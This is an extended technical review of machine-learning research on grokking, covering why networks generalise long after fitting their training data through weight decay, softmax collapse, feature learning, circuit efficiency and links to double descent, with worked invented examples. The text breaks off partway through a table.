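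The main tests trained fully connected networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when softmax collapse began. Higher numerical precision let it rise for longer. With 40% of the pairs in the training set, softmax collapse began before test accuracy had risen at all.

Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly: x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. The network trained on 40% of the pairs now grokked without weight decay, while the norm of its weights rose substantially.

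A second remedy removes the delay by subtracting from each update the part that points along the current weights. With this change to plain gradient descent, a transformer learning subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without overfitting first. An update at right angles to the weights cannot reduce their norm, so this network generalised quickly even though the norm of its weights could only grow.

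The delay also depends on how the input numbers are encoded. These networks normally receive each number as 113 inputs, all but one of them zero. When Prieto and colleagues used 14 random bits per number instead, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together.

On this account, weight decay helps because it shrinks the weights along the same direction in which they grow as the network becomes more confident. Confidence stops rising once the reduction in loss no longer outweighs the penalty on larger weights, and later updates can then improve the network's answers.

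Softmax collapse cannot explain every failure to generalise. Squared error does not use softmax, and it has a fixed target for each output, so scaling up the outputs soon stops helping. This is why Kumar and colleagues could see grokking without weight decay. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings.

### Delay near the interpolation threshold

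*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) calculates the delay for a model that can base its predictions on either a weak but reliable feature or many useless ones. Each label is +1 or −1. The core feature is the label multiplied by a small number ε, and the d nuisance features are random numbers unrelated to the label. The model learns one weight for each nuisance feature, but the weight on the core feature is the product of two trained values. The core feature's contribution to the prediction, θ, therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which makes its growth slow when it starts small.

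The nuisance weights adapt first and fit as much of the labels as they can. With n examples they leave a share ρ = 1 − d/n unexplained, the same remainder that sets the height of the double descent peak in linear regression. Only this remainder still drives the core feature, so learning it takes a time proportional to

1 / (2ερ)

The figures below come from applying their formula to an invented case with 400 examples, ε = 0.01, θ starting at 0.001 and no weight decay. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The middle column is a separate estimate of what the nuisance features achieve alone.

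| Nuisance features | Early training accuracy | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 84% | 740 |
| 360 | 99.9% | 4,300 |
| 380 | nearly 100% | 8,900 |

As the number of nuisance features approaches the number of examples, the model fits its training data better early on and the delay grows. With 200 nuisance features, the model does not fit its training data early on, so the result would hardly count as grokking.

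Very close to the threshold, a model that has mostly learned the core feature can still make many test errors. When θ is 0.9 (its ideal value is 1), test accuracy is 99.9% with 360 nuisance features but only about 84% with 395. The nuisance weights become large near the threshold, as they do at the double descent peak, so θ has to get much closer to 1 before it outweighs them.

Weight decay lengthens the delay here, the opposite of its effect in the ridge proof, and the delay ends even without any. With 360 nuisance features and ε = 0.01, a decay above about 0.00017 keeps the model from ever reaching 95% test accuracy, because it holds back the core feature.

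The main limitation of the analysis is that the core feature is present from the start, so the model only has to learn to use it. The analysis also requires fewer nuisance features than examples. With more, the nuisance weights can fit every label by themselves, and the model does not generalise.

A linear classifier without weight decay can also generalise late. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026), the boundary between the two classes soon points in the right direction, but its offset takes much longer to correct. The delay depends on how unevenly the training points nearest the boundary are split between the classes. Discussing a closely related analysis, Leon (2026) notes in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* that ordinary test data usually show no such delay. The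 delay appears when many test examples lie close to the boundary.

### Starting with the right features

Jeong and colleagues tested the feature-learning explanation more directly by giving a network the features it needs and checking whether the delay disappeared. They used the table of 120 reorderings and trained on 40% of the pairs. All 20 ordinary runs fitted their training data by step 390, but the median run didn't reach 95% test accuracy until step 64,050, with individual runs ranging from 27,600 to 160,500 steps.

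Each coordinate of the embedding assigns one number to each of the 120 reorderings, so it is a point in a 120-dimensional space. Using only the table, Jeong and colleagues calculated a 16-dimensional "right subspace" that contains features sufficient for the task. When they confined the embeddings to this subspace and changed nothing else, the median fell from 64,050 steps to 150. When they only started the embeddings there and then trained normally, the figure was 240 to 270 steps. Confined networks also generalised quickly without weight decay.

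They could also give a network a partial head start. About 13% of the squared norm of random embeddings lies in the right subspace. Rotating the embeddings raises this share without changing their norm, and the time to generalise then followed

steps = t₀ + C / (starting share)^p

where t₀, C and p are fitted constants. Fitted only to rotated runs, the formula predicted 63,158 steps for the ordinary ones, within 1.4% of the measured median. Rotating the embeddings towards a random subspace of the same size had no effect. The exponent p was 3.2 for one set of runs and 4.4 for another, so the shape of the relationship is better established than its numbers.

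In the most informative test, Jeong and colleagues paused ordinary training runs at step 5,000, rotated the embeddings towards the right subspace and resumed training. This cut the delay by a median factor of 2.2, compared with 1.4 for the same rotation at step 30,000. Because changing the features shortened the delay, the features cannot be just a sign of progress made elsewhere in the network.

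Increasing the power of the noise in the updates a hundredfold changed the delay by only 10%. When both noise and weight decay varied, the delay ranged from 45,700 to 137,600 steps, and weight decay accounted for most of that variation.

The delay also depends on how quickly a network memorises the training data. With mini-batches, ordinary networks memorised the data and generalised at almost the same time, so there was almost no delay to remove. Using the right subspace still made generalisation 74 times faster.

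The experiment leaves open why an ordinary network takes about 64,000 steps to find the subspace, and not far fewer or far more.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Varying weight decay is the most common experiment on grokking, but it does little to separate these explanations, because most of them predict a longer delay when decay is weaker:

| Explanation | Effect of weaker decay on the delay | With no decay | Must the weights shrink? |
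|---|---|---|---|
| Weights start too large | longer, in inverse proportion | no generalisation | yes |
| Lazy to rich training | usually longer | generalises, often later | no |
| Growing confidence | longer | may stall from rounding errors | no |
| Nuisance features near the threshold | shorter | generalises | no |
| Search for the right subspace | usually longer | quick if it starts in the subspace | no |

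Experiments that control the weight norm separately are more useful for testing whether it causes the delay. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay without changing the starting norm, and Prieto and colleagues removed it with updates that could not shrink the weights. Networks can therefore generalise without shrinking their weights, though shrinkage may still determine how quickly they generalise when trained with weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between norm and grokking as widely observed but the norm's causal role as unclear.

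The rotation experiment changed the delay greatly while keeping the starting norm fixed, which is further evidence against that norm as the main cause. The experiment doesn't directly refute the norm-separation law, because the law uses the norm at memorisation, which the rotation may have changed.

The lazy-to-rich and subspace-search accounts are largely compatible, and both predict a long delay when the starting features are poorly suited to the task. Reducing the output scale shortens the delay because the features change sooner. Rotating the embeddings also shortens it, because the features then need to change less.

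The results conflict most clearly on weight decay, which ends the delay in the ridge proof but prolongs it in the model of Gning and Dohmatob. The two analyses cover opposite cases. In the ridge proof there are more features than examples, so the data leave some weights undetermined and only decay can correct them. Gning and Dohmatob assume fewer nuisance features than examples, so the data determine every weight, and decay mainly holds back the useful one.

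## Whether hidden representations change suddenly or gradually

When test accuracy jumps, the network's features may have only just changed, or they may have been improving for a long time without affecting its answers. Nanda and colleagues found that restricted loss fell long before test accuracy rose, which suggests the features changed gradually. Researchers who use more general measurements disagree about the timing, partly because they measure different things.

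### How steady improvement can look like a jump

The margin is the correct label's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong labels. An answer counts as correct if its margin is positive, however small. In a hypothetical case, the margins on held-out examples are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean rises by 1 every 1,000 steps. The loss below is calculated from only the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label.

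| Step | Average margin | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | −3 | 0.1% | 3.1 |
| 4,000 | −1 | 16% | 1.4 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 84% | 0.4 |
| 8,000 | 3 | 99.9% | 0.1 |

The margins improve at a constant speed, but accuracy climbs from 2% to 98% between steps 3,000 and 7,000. If the margins had a standard deviation of 0.25, the same climb would take 1,000 steps. How sharply accuracy jumps therefore depends on how similar the examples are, as well as on how fast the network changes. The cells of an arithmetic table probably vary less in difficulty than photographs do, which would make their accuracy curves steeper.

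The loss column shows why this cannot be the whole explanation of grokking. Loss has no threshold, so in the example it falls steadily while accuracy is still near zero. In the runs of Power and colleagues and of Nanda and colleagues, however, test loss rose or stayed high before test accuracy improved, so the margins on held-out examples were probably not improving steadily. If the features were improving during that time, something must have kept them from improving the model's answers.

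### Measuring the features and the readout separately

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues suspect that the apparent suddenness comes from the readout, a network's final layer. *Two Speeds of Learning* tracks the readout and the encoder, which is everything before the final layer, separately through training, mainly with three measurements.

Critical dimension measures how well the features separate the classes. The features of each class form a cloud of points, and the critical dimension is roughly the number of randomly chosen dimensions the clouds must be projected onto for a flat boundary to separate them half the time. A low value means that the classes are easy to tell apart from most angles, not only the best one.

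For example, suppose two clouds of points have centres 2 units apart and a standard deviation of 0.5 along the line between them. The best boundary classifies 97.7% of the points correctly, however far the clouds spread sideways. If the points are projected onto a line at 45 degrees to the first, the best boundary classifies 97.5% correctly when the sideways standard deviation is 0.1, but only 58% when it is 5. The clouds with the larger sideways spread would have a higher critical dimension.

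Chou and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a linear probe, a new final layer, on the same training examples with strong weight decay. If the probe does better on test examples than the network's original final layer, the features contain information that the network is not using.

Kernel alignment measures how closely the similarity between examples' features matches whether they share a label, across all pairs of examples. Under simplified conditions, it indicates how quickly a new readout would begin to learn from those features. Chou and colleagues calculate it separately for training and test examples, and take a large gap as a sign that updates to the readout favour the training examples.

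### Change before test accuracy rises

The experiments used fully connected networks and transformers trained on addition modulo 113, composition of the 120 permutations of five objects, and sparse parity, in which the label depends on 3 of 40 input bits. The critical dimension fell gradually. Before test accuracy began to rise, the critical dimension had already gone through about 20% to 80% of its total drop on training examples and 5% to 50% of its drop on test examples. The rise was counted as starting early, usually when test accuracy passed 5% of its eventual maximum.

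This contradicts a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which the features stay fixed until generalisation begins. It is weaker evidence that useful features form steadily. A network can separate its training examples better just by memorising their labels, so the figures for test examples matter more. At the low end of that range, 95% of the improvement came after test accuracy had started to rise. The percentages also include changes made while the network was still fitting its training data, so they do not isolate the flat stretch that follows. Each combination of task and network had three runs, and the parity transformer grokked in only one of its three.

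The gap in alignment between training and test examples was typically largest after the network had fitted its training data but before test accuracy rose, and it shrank as test accuracy caught up. Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout quickly adapts to the training examples while the encoder is still improving, and that grokking ends when the features are good enough for both sets.

The evidence about the readout is indirect because the alignment calculation uses the features and the labels but not the readout's weights. The gap therefore means that the encoder itself arranges training examples better than test examples, so some of the memorisation must happen in the encoder. The gap was much smaller in comparison networks that did not grok, but those networks differed in several ways. For the reorderings, the fully connected comparison network trained on 75% of the table instead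 of 42%, and its output scale was a hundredth as large.

The geometry of the features also depended on the architecture. The class clouds shrank in both fully connected networks and transformers. In fully connected networks, the clouds' centres came to point in more similar directions, and the directions in which the clouds spread became less similar. The reverse happened in transformers. Chou and colleagues infer that the two architectures reach similar accuracy curves in different ways. They give conflicting explanations of whether similar directions of spread help or hinder separation, so it is hard to tell which of these changes improved the features.

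### Damaged features on MNIST and under label noise

Chou and colleagues describe the MNIST experiment in *Omnigrok* as spurious grokking, in which the delay comes from deteriorating features and a poorly fitted readout. They reproduced the experiment with 1,000 training digits and starting weights six times the standard size. Before test accuracy rose, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased, so the features were getting worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe.

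As further evidence of a bad training recipe, they compare the network's final test accuracy of about 80% with the "near 98%" that a support vector machine can reach. This is an older kind of classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between classes. But they give no source for the 98% and do not say how many digits the machine was trained on, while their network was trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 available. Without a test that trains both on the same 1,000 digits, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the large weights and how much from the small training set.

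Their control experiment has a similar weakness, because they restored the standard starting weights and raised the number of training digits to 10,000 at the same time. Kumar and colleagues provide better evidence that scale matters, since they removed the delay on MNIST by reducing the output scale. The probe is also a fairer comparison than the support vector machine, because it was trained on the same digits as the network.

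The MNIST delay vanishes under standard training, but that does not make it spurious, because the delay on arithmetic tables also vanished when Chou and colleagues changed the training recipe. The falling probe accuracy is a better reason to treat MNIST differently.

They apply the same measurements to epoch-wise double descent in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with label noise. While test accuracy was falling, the critical dimension rose, the alignment fell and the probe's accuracy levelled off. The probe was also more accurate than the network's own readout when judged against correct labels. This fits Stephenson and Lee's finding that setting the final layer to its fully trained values removes the rise in test error between the two descents. However, if the probe was trained on corrected labels, some of its advantage came from having better labels than the network.

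As test accuracy recovered, the features of the training images became more closely aligned with the noisy labels than with the correct ones. Chou and colleagues conclude that the wrong labels were now driving the updates to the readout. That explains how the network memorises the noise, but not why its test accuracy improves at the same time. The warning signs and the double descent both disappeared when they removed the label noise.

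### Neural collapse or flatness

Measurements like these show what changes alongside test accuracy, but not whether generalisation depends on those changes. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tested this by suppressing flatness and neural collapse, which both often accompany good generalisation.

In neural collapse, which often appears late in training, the features of each class contract towards a single point and the points for different classes spread out evenly. Han and colleagues track it by dividing the spread within classes by the squared distance between class centres. They also measure flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Their version, relative flatness, combines the curvature of the loss with the size of the final layer's weights so that merely rescaling the network does not affect it.

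In a transformer that grokked modular arithmetic, the features began to cluster while the network was still memorising, but the loss became flat only at about the time validation accuracy rose. Whether the change looks gradual or sudden in this run therefore depends on which of the two is measured.

Han and colleagues then trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded loose, overlapping clusters. Neural collapse did not develop, but validation accuracy was unaffected. This is good evidence that a network can generalise without neural collapse.

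Next they rewarded sharpness, the opposite of flatness. A ResNet10 trained on CIFAR-10 had low validation accuracy until they removed the reward at epoch 200, and then its accuracy rose quickly. An image transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes behaved similarly when they removed the reward at epoch 150.

Networks rewarded for sharpness throughout training generalised less well than normally trained ones, but they did generalise, so "necessary" is too strong a word for this result. Their validation accuracy reached about 60% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78% under normal training, and 38% on the ImageNet classes, compared with 43%. Random guessing would score 10% and 1%.

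The intervention rewarded sharpness, which also discourages confident predictions. The curvature of cross-entropy depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability assigned to a label, and this product falls from 0.09 when p is 0.9 to 0.0099 when p is 0.99. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the reward conflicts with the ordinary loss. They also applied standard regularisation after removing the reward, which may have contributed to the recovery.

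Full neural collapse provably leads to relative flatness as the final layer's weights grow, which helps explain why the two often occur together. However, encouraging flatness does not improve generalisation much, and ordinary training may already favour flat solutions.

### Fitting followed by compression

*A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (de Mello Koch and Ghosh, 2025) proposes that a network first fits its training data quickly, then slowly discards unneeded details of the input. The paper tracks this using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. On this account, a hidden layer's information about the input rises during fitting and falls during the second phase, called compression, while its information about the answer stays roughly constant in that second phase.

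Two-layer transformers were trained without weight decay on two tasks, division modulo 96 and composing the 120 permutations of five elements. In the division run, the network had fitted its training data by about step 5,000, and test accuracy reached its maximum at about step 100,000. The hidden representations' information about the input peaked at about the time the network fitted the training data and test accuracy began to rise. In the permutation run, it peaked at about step 100,000, again when test accuracy began to rise. If compression, meaning the loss of this information, starts only at the peak, it may explain why test accuracy improves but not why the improvement is delayed.

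The mutual-information figures are also hard to interpret. If every input produces different features, the features identify the input exactly, and the mutual information stays constant however the network rearranges them. For 9,000 equally likely inputs, it would be about 13 bits. A method that treats nearby features as identical can still show a fall, but its size and timing depend on how close features must be to count as identical. De Mello Koch and Ghosh do not say how they estimated the information, and they did not intervene to speed up or block compression.

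Other measurements of simplification avoid this problem. A network that uses max(x, 0) divides its inputs into regions and computes a different linear function in each. For instance, max(x, 0) + max(x − 1, 0) has a slope of 0 below x = 0, 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and 2 above x = 1, so the boundaries between its regions are at 0 and 1. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) count how many hidden units have a boundary passing through a small neighbourhood of a data point, and call this number the point's local complexity.

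In most of their runs, local complexity around the data fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, which always began before any delayed improvement, the boundaries moved away from the data and gathered where the network switches from one class to another. Training on more randomly labelled digits lengthened the rise and delayed the second fall, as one would expect if memorisation requires many boundaries near the data.

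The delayed improvement often did not show up in ordinary test accuracy. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes, only after about 10,000 steps. By step 200,000 it was almost as accurate on them as on ordinary test images, although its accuracy on the ordinary images had levelled off much earlier.

Local complexity does not indicate good predictions in every network. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activity over a mini-batch, the delayed resistance to adversarial examples disappeared or came much later. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising. Humayun and colleagues have no theory of why the boundaries move so late. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) calls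 the theory of how these regions change during training a major open problem, even for shallow networks.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measure the complexity of the whole network by how small a file its weights can be compressed into. Much of what the weights store is random detail left over from their starting values and from training, so DeMoss and colleagues simplify the weights as far as they can without changing the training loss by more than a set tolerance before compressing them. The resulting files are 30 to 40 times smaller than with ordinary compression.

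The complexity of regularised networks learning arithmetic tables rose during memorisation and fell as the networks generalised. Without regularisation, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalised. The rise and fall appeared at every tolerance tested.

For their main curves, DeMoss and colleagues allowed the simplified network's loss to differ from the original's by up to 1. A network with almost no training loss could therefore, once simplified, assign the right answers a typical probability of only 37%, which is a noticeable change from the original. They also used a regulariser designed to make networks compressible, so training pushed complexity down directly in those runs. Their unregularised networks failed to generalise, but those of de Mello Koch and Ghosh generalised without weight decay.

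### Measurements that are still changing

These studies follow their measurements through training. It is riskier to take one reading when test accuracy rises and treat it as a property of the finished network. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, examined this practice using the effective rank of the embeddings, which is roughly the number of independent directions they use:

effective rank = exp(−Σ q ln q)

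Here q is each direction's share of the sum of the squared singular values. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give an effective rank of 1.4.

Truong trained small fully connected networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, fixing the weight norm at a different value in each set of runs. When test accuracy reached 90%, the effective rank was typically three to five times its final value. In the addition networks that grokked fastest, it fell from about 50 to about 7. The rank settled a median of 17,000 steps after grokking in the multiplication networks and 18,000 in the addition networks, about as long as the networks had taken to grok.

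Measuring effective rank early can also hide differences between networks. Two neighbouring norm settings gave ranks of 46 and 48 at grokking but 42 and 12 at the end of training. The setting that ended at 42 never quite reached 100% test accuracy. In a transformer trained until the rank had settled, the early measurement overstated the final rank by a smaller factor, about 1.3 to 1.5.

The timing of compression also depended on the architecture. By the time of grokking, a transformer without normalisation had completed 87% of its total fall in rank and a fully connected network 66%. Adding layer normalisation, which standardises the activity within each example, cut the transformer's figure to 25%. This comparison used few runs, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than the percentages. Truong suspected that layer normalisation delays compression by making the network insensitive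 to the scale of its inputs, and tested this with a simpler normalisation of the embeddings. With that change, the network still completed 90% of its compression before grokking, which counts against the explanation.

Different measurements on the same kind of task can also settle at different times, some before grokking and others after it. Truong cites a measure of how well a network's waves are synchronised, which reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking on modular addition. Rank settles long after grokking, so even a long run can end too early to show its final value. In some networks with weak weight decay, the rank held steady at about 22 after grokking and then dropped to about 4.

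Truong's warning applies more to comparisons between networks at the moment of grokking than to studies that take measurements throughout training. Truong does not say that any particular study drew a wrong conclusion from an early measurement.

### What a test curve can reveal

A reliable rise in test accuracy means that the network's answers, and therefore its weights, have changed. But the accuracy curve does not separate the effects of the features from those of the readout, or show when the useful features began to form. While accuracy is flat near chance level, the features may be improving, as in the arithmetic experiments of Chou and colleagues, or deteriorating, as in their MNIST run. While accuracy is flat near 100%, compression can continue for thousands of steps.

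When the test set is small, even the rise in accuracy could be due to chance. Ootani evaluated each run about 150 times on tasks with 30 test cells. In four cases, networks appeared to beat the highest accuracy their training data allowed when Ootani used the best score from each run, but not when he used the final score. A network with a 14% chance of getting each cell right would have a better than even chance of scoring at least 10 out of 30 (33%) at least once in 150 independent tests. Successive tests of one network are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but the best score is still biased upwards.

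Recording test loss alongside accuracy helps, because a steady fall in loss before accuracy jumps would suggest that accuracy's threshold is hiding gradual improvement. If loss stays high, the features may still be improving. A linear probe trained on the features from saved copies of the network can detect this if a linear readout can already use the improvement. A probe that does no better than the network leaves the question open, because features can be partly formed before any linear readout can use them.

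## Competition between memorising and generalising solutions as a joint explanation

In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, a general solution to modular addition grew while the network still relied on memorised answers. Both solutions fit the training data, so it is not obvious why training replaces memorisation with the general solution. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the general solution takes over because it needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Other researchers have extended this idea to double descent.

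### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues use "circuit" loosely, for any mechanism in the network that turns inputs into logits. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. Training with weight decay roughly minimises

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × squared norm of the weights

where α is the strength of the decay. Once the network answers every training example correctly, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy, but they require larger weights, which the second term penalises. An efficient circuit gets more logit for the same penalty, so training ends up making it stronger.

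For this to produce grokking, the general circuit must be more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough by running a simulation that replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables and trained only the strength of each. Test loss fell late, after the general table's strength began to grow at around step 2,500. It never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and it fell without delay when both tables learned at the same speed. Varma and colleagues leave open why general circuits develop slowly in real networks.

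The simulation's assumptions also determine how the two circuits share the work. Multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its logits by c^κ, so if a logit of 1 takes a norm of P, a logit of w takes P × w^(1/κ). For κ below 2, the cheapest way to reach a given total logit splits it in the ratio

general / memorising = (P of memorising / P of general)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

In the simulation, κ is 1.2, and P is 1 for the general table and 2 for the memorising one, so the ratio is 2³ = 8. On a new input, the right answer outweighs the wrong one by 8 to 1. If P were the same for both tables, the ratio would be 1 and neither answer would outweigh the other. With κ above 2, the optimal arrangement uses only one table.

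### The critical dataset size

Each extra training example gives a memorising circuit one more answer to store, so it needs a larger norm to keep its logits at the same level. A general circuit already answers the new example correctly and doesn't have to change. The invented numbers below give the norm that each circuit needs to reach a logit of 10:

| Training examples | Memorising circuit | General circuit | Favoured by weight decay |
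|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 30 | memorising |
| 900 | 30 | 30 | neither |
| 1,600 | 40 | 30 | general |
| 3,600 | 60 | 30 | general |

The memorising and generalising circuits incur the same weight penalty at 900 examples, which is the critical dataset size here. A network trained on far fewer examples should memorise them and never generalise, while one trained on far more should eventually generalise. The strength of weight decay should not change the critical size, because it scales the penalty equally for both circuits.

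Varma and colleagues measured the parameter norm each solution needs in real networks by training one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They used random labels to study memorisation, since these leave no rule to learn. To study generalisation, they used large training sets and kept only networks whose logits came almost entirely from the trigonometric solution. The norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of training examples in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the generalising ones. It also varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

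Random labels probably exaggerate the resources a network needs to memorise real sums. A network can store one answer for both 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, but completely random labels give them different answers. This would affect where the lines cross more than whether they do.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory predicts that a network can lose its general solution if its training set shrinks. In the invented example, a network that has generalised from 3,600 examples should go back to memorising if training continues on only 400 of them. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalised, then continued on small subsets. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Test accuracy remained high with the larger subsets but fell nearly to zero with the smaller ones, and the change between them was sharp. Varying the strength of weight decay had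 almost no effect on these results. Nine other tables gave similar results, and on most of them weight decay again did not affect where the change occurred.

Networks often lose old abilities when they train on new material, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Here the researchers only removed examples, so new material cannot have displaced the general solution. The result is good evidence for the theory because few other explanations of grokking give a reason to expect it.

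Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, and a network might generalise late but only partly. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs each, and at least six clearly semi-grokked, including one that levelled off at a test accuracy of 83%. Other networks levelled off only temporarily. One trained on 1,532 pairs stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs, then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that it had found a more efficient general circuit, and that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised fully with more training. Semi-grokking is therefore weaker support for the theory than ungrokking, and the theory predicted only that it could happen.

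They also acknowledge that a single critical size is too simple. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. The balance depends on both the number of examples and which circuits training happens to find.

The explanation's biggest gap is that it depends on weight decay, but some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has a similar but weaker bias towards efficient circuits, which would also explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker.

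### Two solutions in one network

If the two solutions compete inside a network, it should be possible to find them there. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for them in networks learning sparse parity, where only three of the 40 input bits were relevant. Each network had 1,000 hidden units and was trained on 1,000 examples. At each stage of training, the researchers removed hidden units, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same.

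The number of units that Merrill and colleagues had to keep fell by orders of magnitude just as the network began to generalise. Five runs ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units. Three binary inputs have 2³ = 8 possible combinations, so eight units could each detect one of them. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six units. A four-unit solution exists, but training never produced it.

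The units that ended up in this small subnetwork had about the same average norm as the others until shortly before test accuracy rose. Their weights then grew quickly while those of the other units slowly shrank. After the change, the small subnetwork alone reproduced the full network's predictions, and the remaining units matched them less and less closely.

Some of this follows from the method, because Merrill and colleagues picked the subnetwork by the size of its weights in the finished network, so those weights must have grown at some point. The timing is more informative, because the selection didn't depend on whether the weights grew when the network began to generalise. But they didn't block the growth to see whether the network would still generalise. They also note that the earlier, denser network is "not exactly memorizing", since on modular addition it already answers sums whose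 terms it has seen in the opposite order.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, separated the two solutions more directly by putting wrong answers in the training data. They trained two-layer networks on half of the table for addition modulo 97 and randomised the labels of 35% of the training sums. A network can fit a false sum such as 2 + 3 = 41 only by memorising it. Without weight decay, the networks fitted nearly all the false sums and still got almost every held-out sum right.

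To find out which units did which job, Doshi and colleagues measured how concentrated each unit's weights were on a few wave frequencies. The measure is 1 when all the weight is at one frequency and 1/97 when it is spread evenly over all of them. The units fell into two groups. When the researchers removed units starting with the least concentrated, the network lost the false sums it had memorised, but test accuracy stayed high. Starting with the most concentrated lowered test accuracy but left the memorised sums intact. These interventions are better evidence for separate solutions than the growth of weights in the parity networks.

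With a weight decay of 15, the networks first memorised the false labels and later stopped reproducing them. They then gave the correct answer even to sums with a false label, so training accuracy settled near 65% while test accuracy reached 100%. Dropout had a similar effect. Batch normalisation left the memorising units in place but reduced their output.

The circuit-efficiency explanation fits this result with one change. In ordinary grokking, both circuits fit all the training data, but here the generalising circuit cannot fit the false sums. Memorising them lowers the training loss but increases the weight norm, so the outcome depends on the strength of weight decay, whereas the critical dataset size does not. At a weight decay of 5, the networks kept only some of the false sums. At 20, they generalised and then lost everything they had learned, because their weights shrank almost to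 zero. This collapse occurred only with certain activation functions and optimisers.

### Patterns learned at different speeds

The experiments with corrupted tables resemble those on double descent, where large networks memorise wrong labels and still predict well. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argue that grokking and double descent both come from a network learning three kinds of pattern at different speeds. Heuristics are quick to learn and carry over to new examples. Overfitting patterns take slightly longer and do not carry over. Slow patterns carry over well, and training eventually shifts the network towards them.

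In their model, the share of training examples that pattern i classifies correctly, p, follows an S-shaped curve over time t:

p(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

Here γ is the most the pattern can cover, a is its learning speed, and b is the time at which it covers half of γ. A training example counts as correct if any pattern covers it. Test accuracy depends on how well the patterns in use generalise.

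In this invented example, heuristics and slow patterns always generalise and overfitting patterns never do. Changing only the γ of the heuristic and the slow pattern switches the result between double descent and grokking. For double descent, the heuristic covers 60% of the examples and the slow pattern covers 80%. For grokking, they cover 2% and 100%.

| Patterns learned so far | Double descent: training accuracy | Double descent: test accuracy | Grokking: training accuracy | Grokking: test accuracy |
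|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 60% | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| Heuristic and overfitting | 100% | 30% | 100% | 1% |
| All three | 100% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

On this view, grokking is double descent with almost no first descent. Davies and colleagues found a slight first descent in division modulo 97. Early in training, the network learns that zero divided by anything is zero, and test accuracy briefly rises above chance. Accuracy on the other equations then falls below chance as the network memorises. Only 96 of the 9,312 equations have zero as the numerator, so the rule adds about one percentage point to accuracy, and the rise is hard to see on an ordinary plot.

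The model shows that one mechanism can produce both curves, but it is flexible enough to fit many others. It assumes that training favours the slow pattern without explaining why, which the circuit efficiency account tries to do. Like the two-phase account of de Mello Koch and Ghosh, it mainly describes the order of events.

Davies and colleagues did make one testable prediction, that if making a network larger has the same effect as training it for longer, grokking should also appear as network size increases. They trained transformers of many widths on the division table for up to 400,000 steps. As width grew, training accuracy became nearly perfect well before test accuracy rose, and test loss fell, climbed steeply and fell again. They call this model-wise grokking. However, all the networks had the same number of steps, so the wider ones may simply have got through the delay between fitting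 the training data and generalising, while the narrower ones were still in it.

### Four zones of model size and data

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, added network size to the theory of Varma and colleagues. They trained one-layer transformers of different widths on addition modulo 113. Wider networks could memorise more random labels, and they needed less data to generalise. A network of width 64 came close to perfect validation accuracy with 3,000 training pairs, but one of width 32 needed 4,000. Memorisation capacity therefore rises with width while the critical dataset size falls, and the two lines divide the map of width and data into four zones:

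| Zone | Size of the training set | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | above memorisation capacity | memorises part of the data, then in some runs generalises, which raises training accuracy too |
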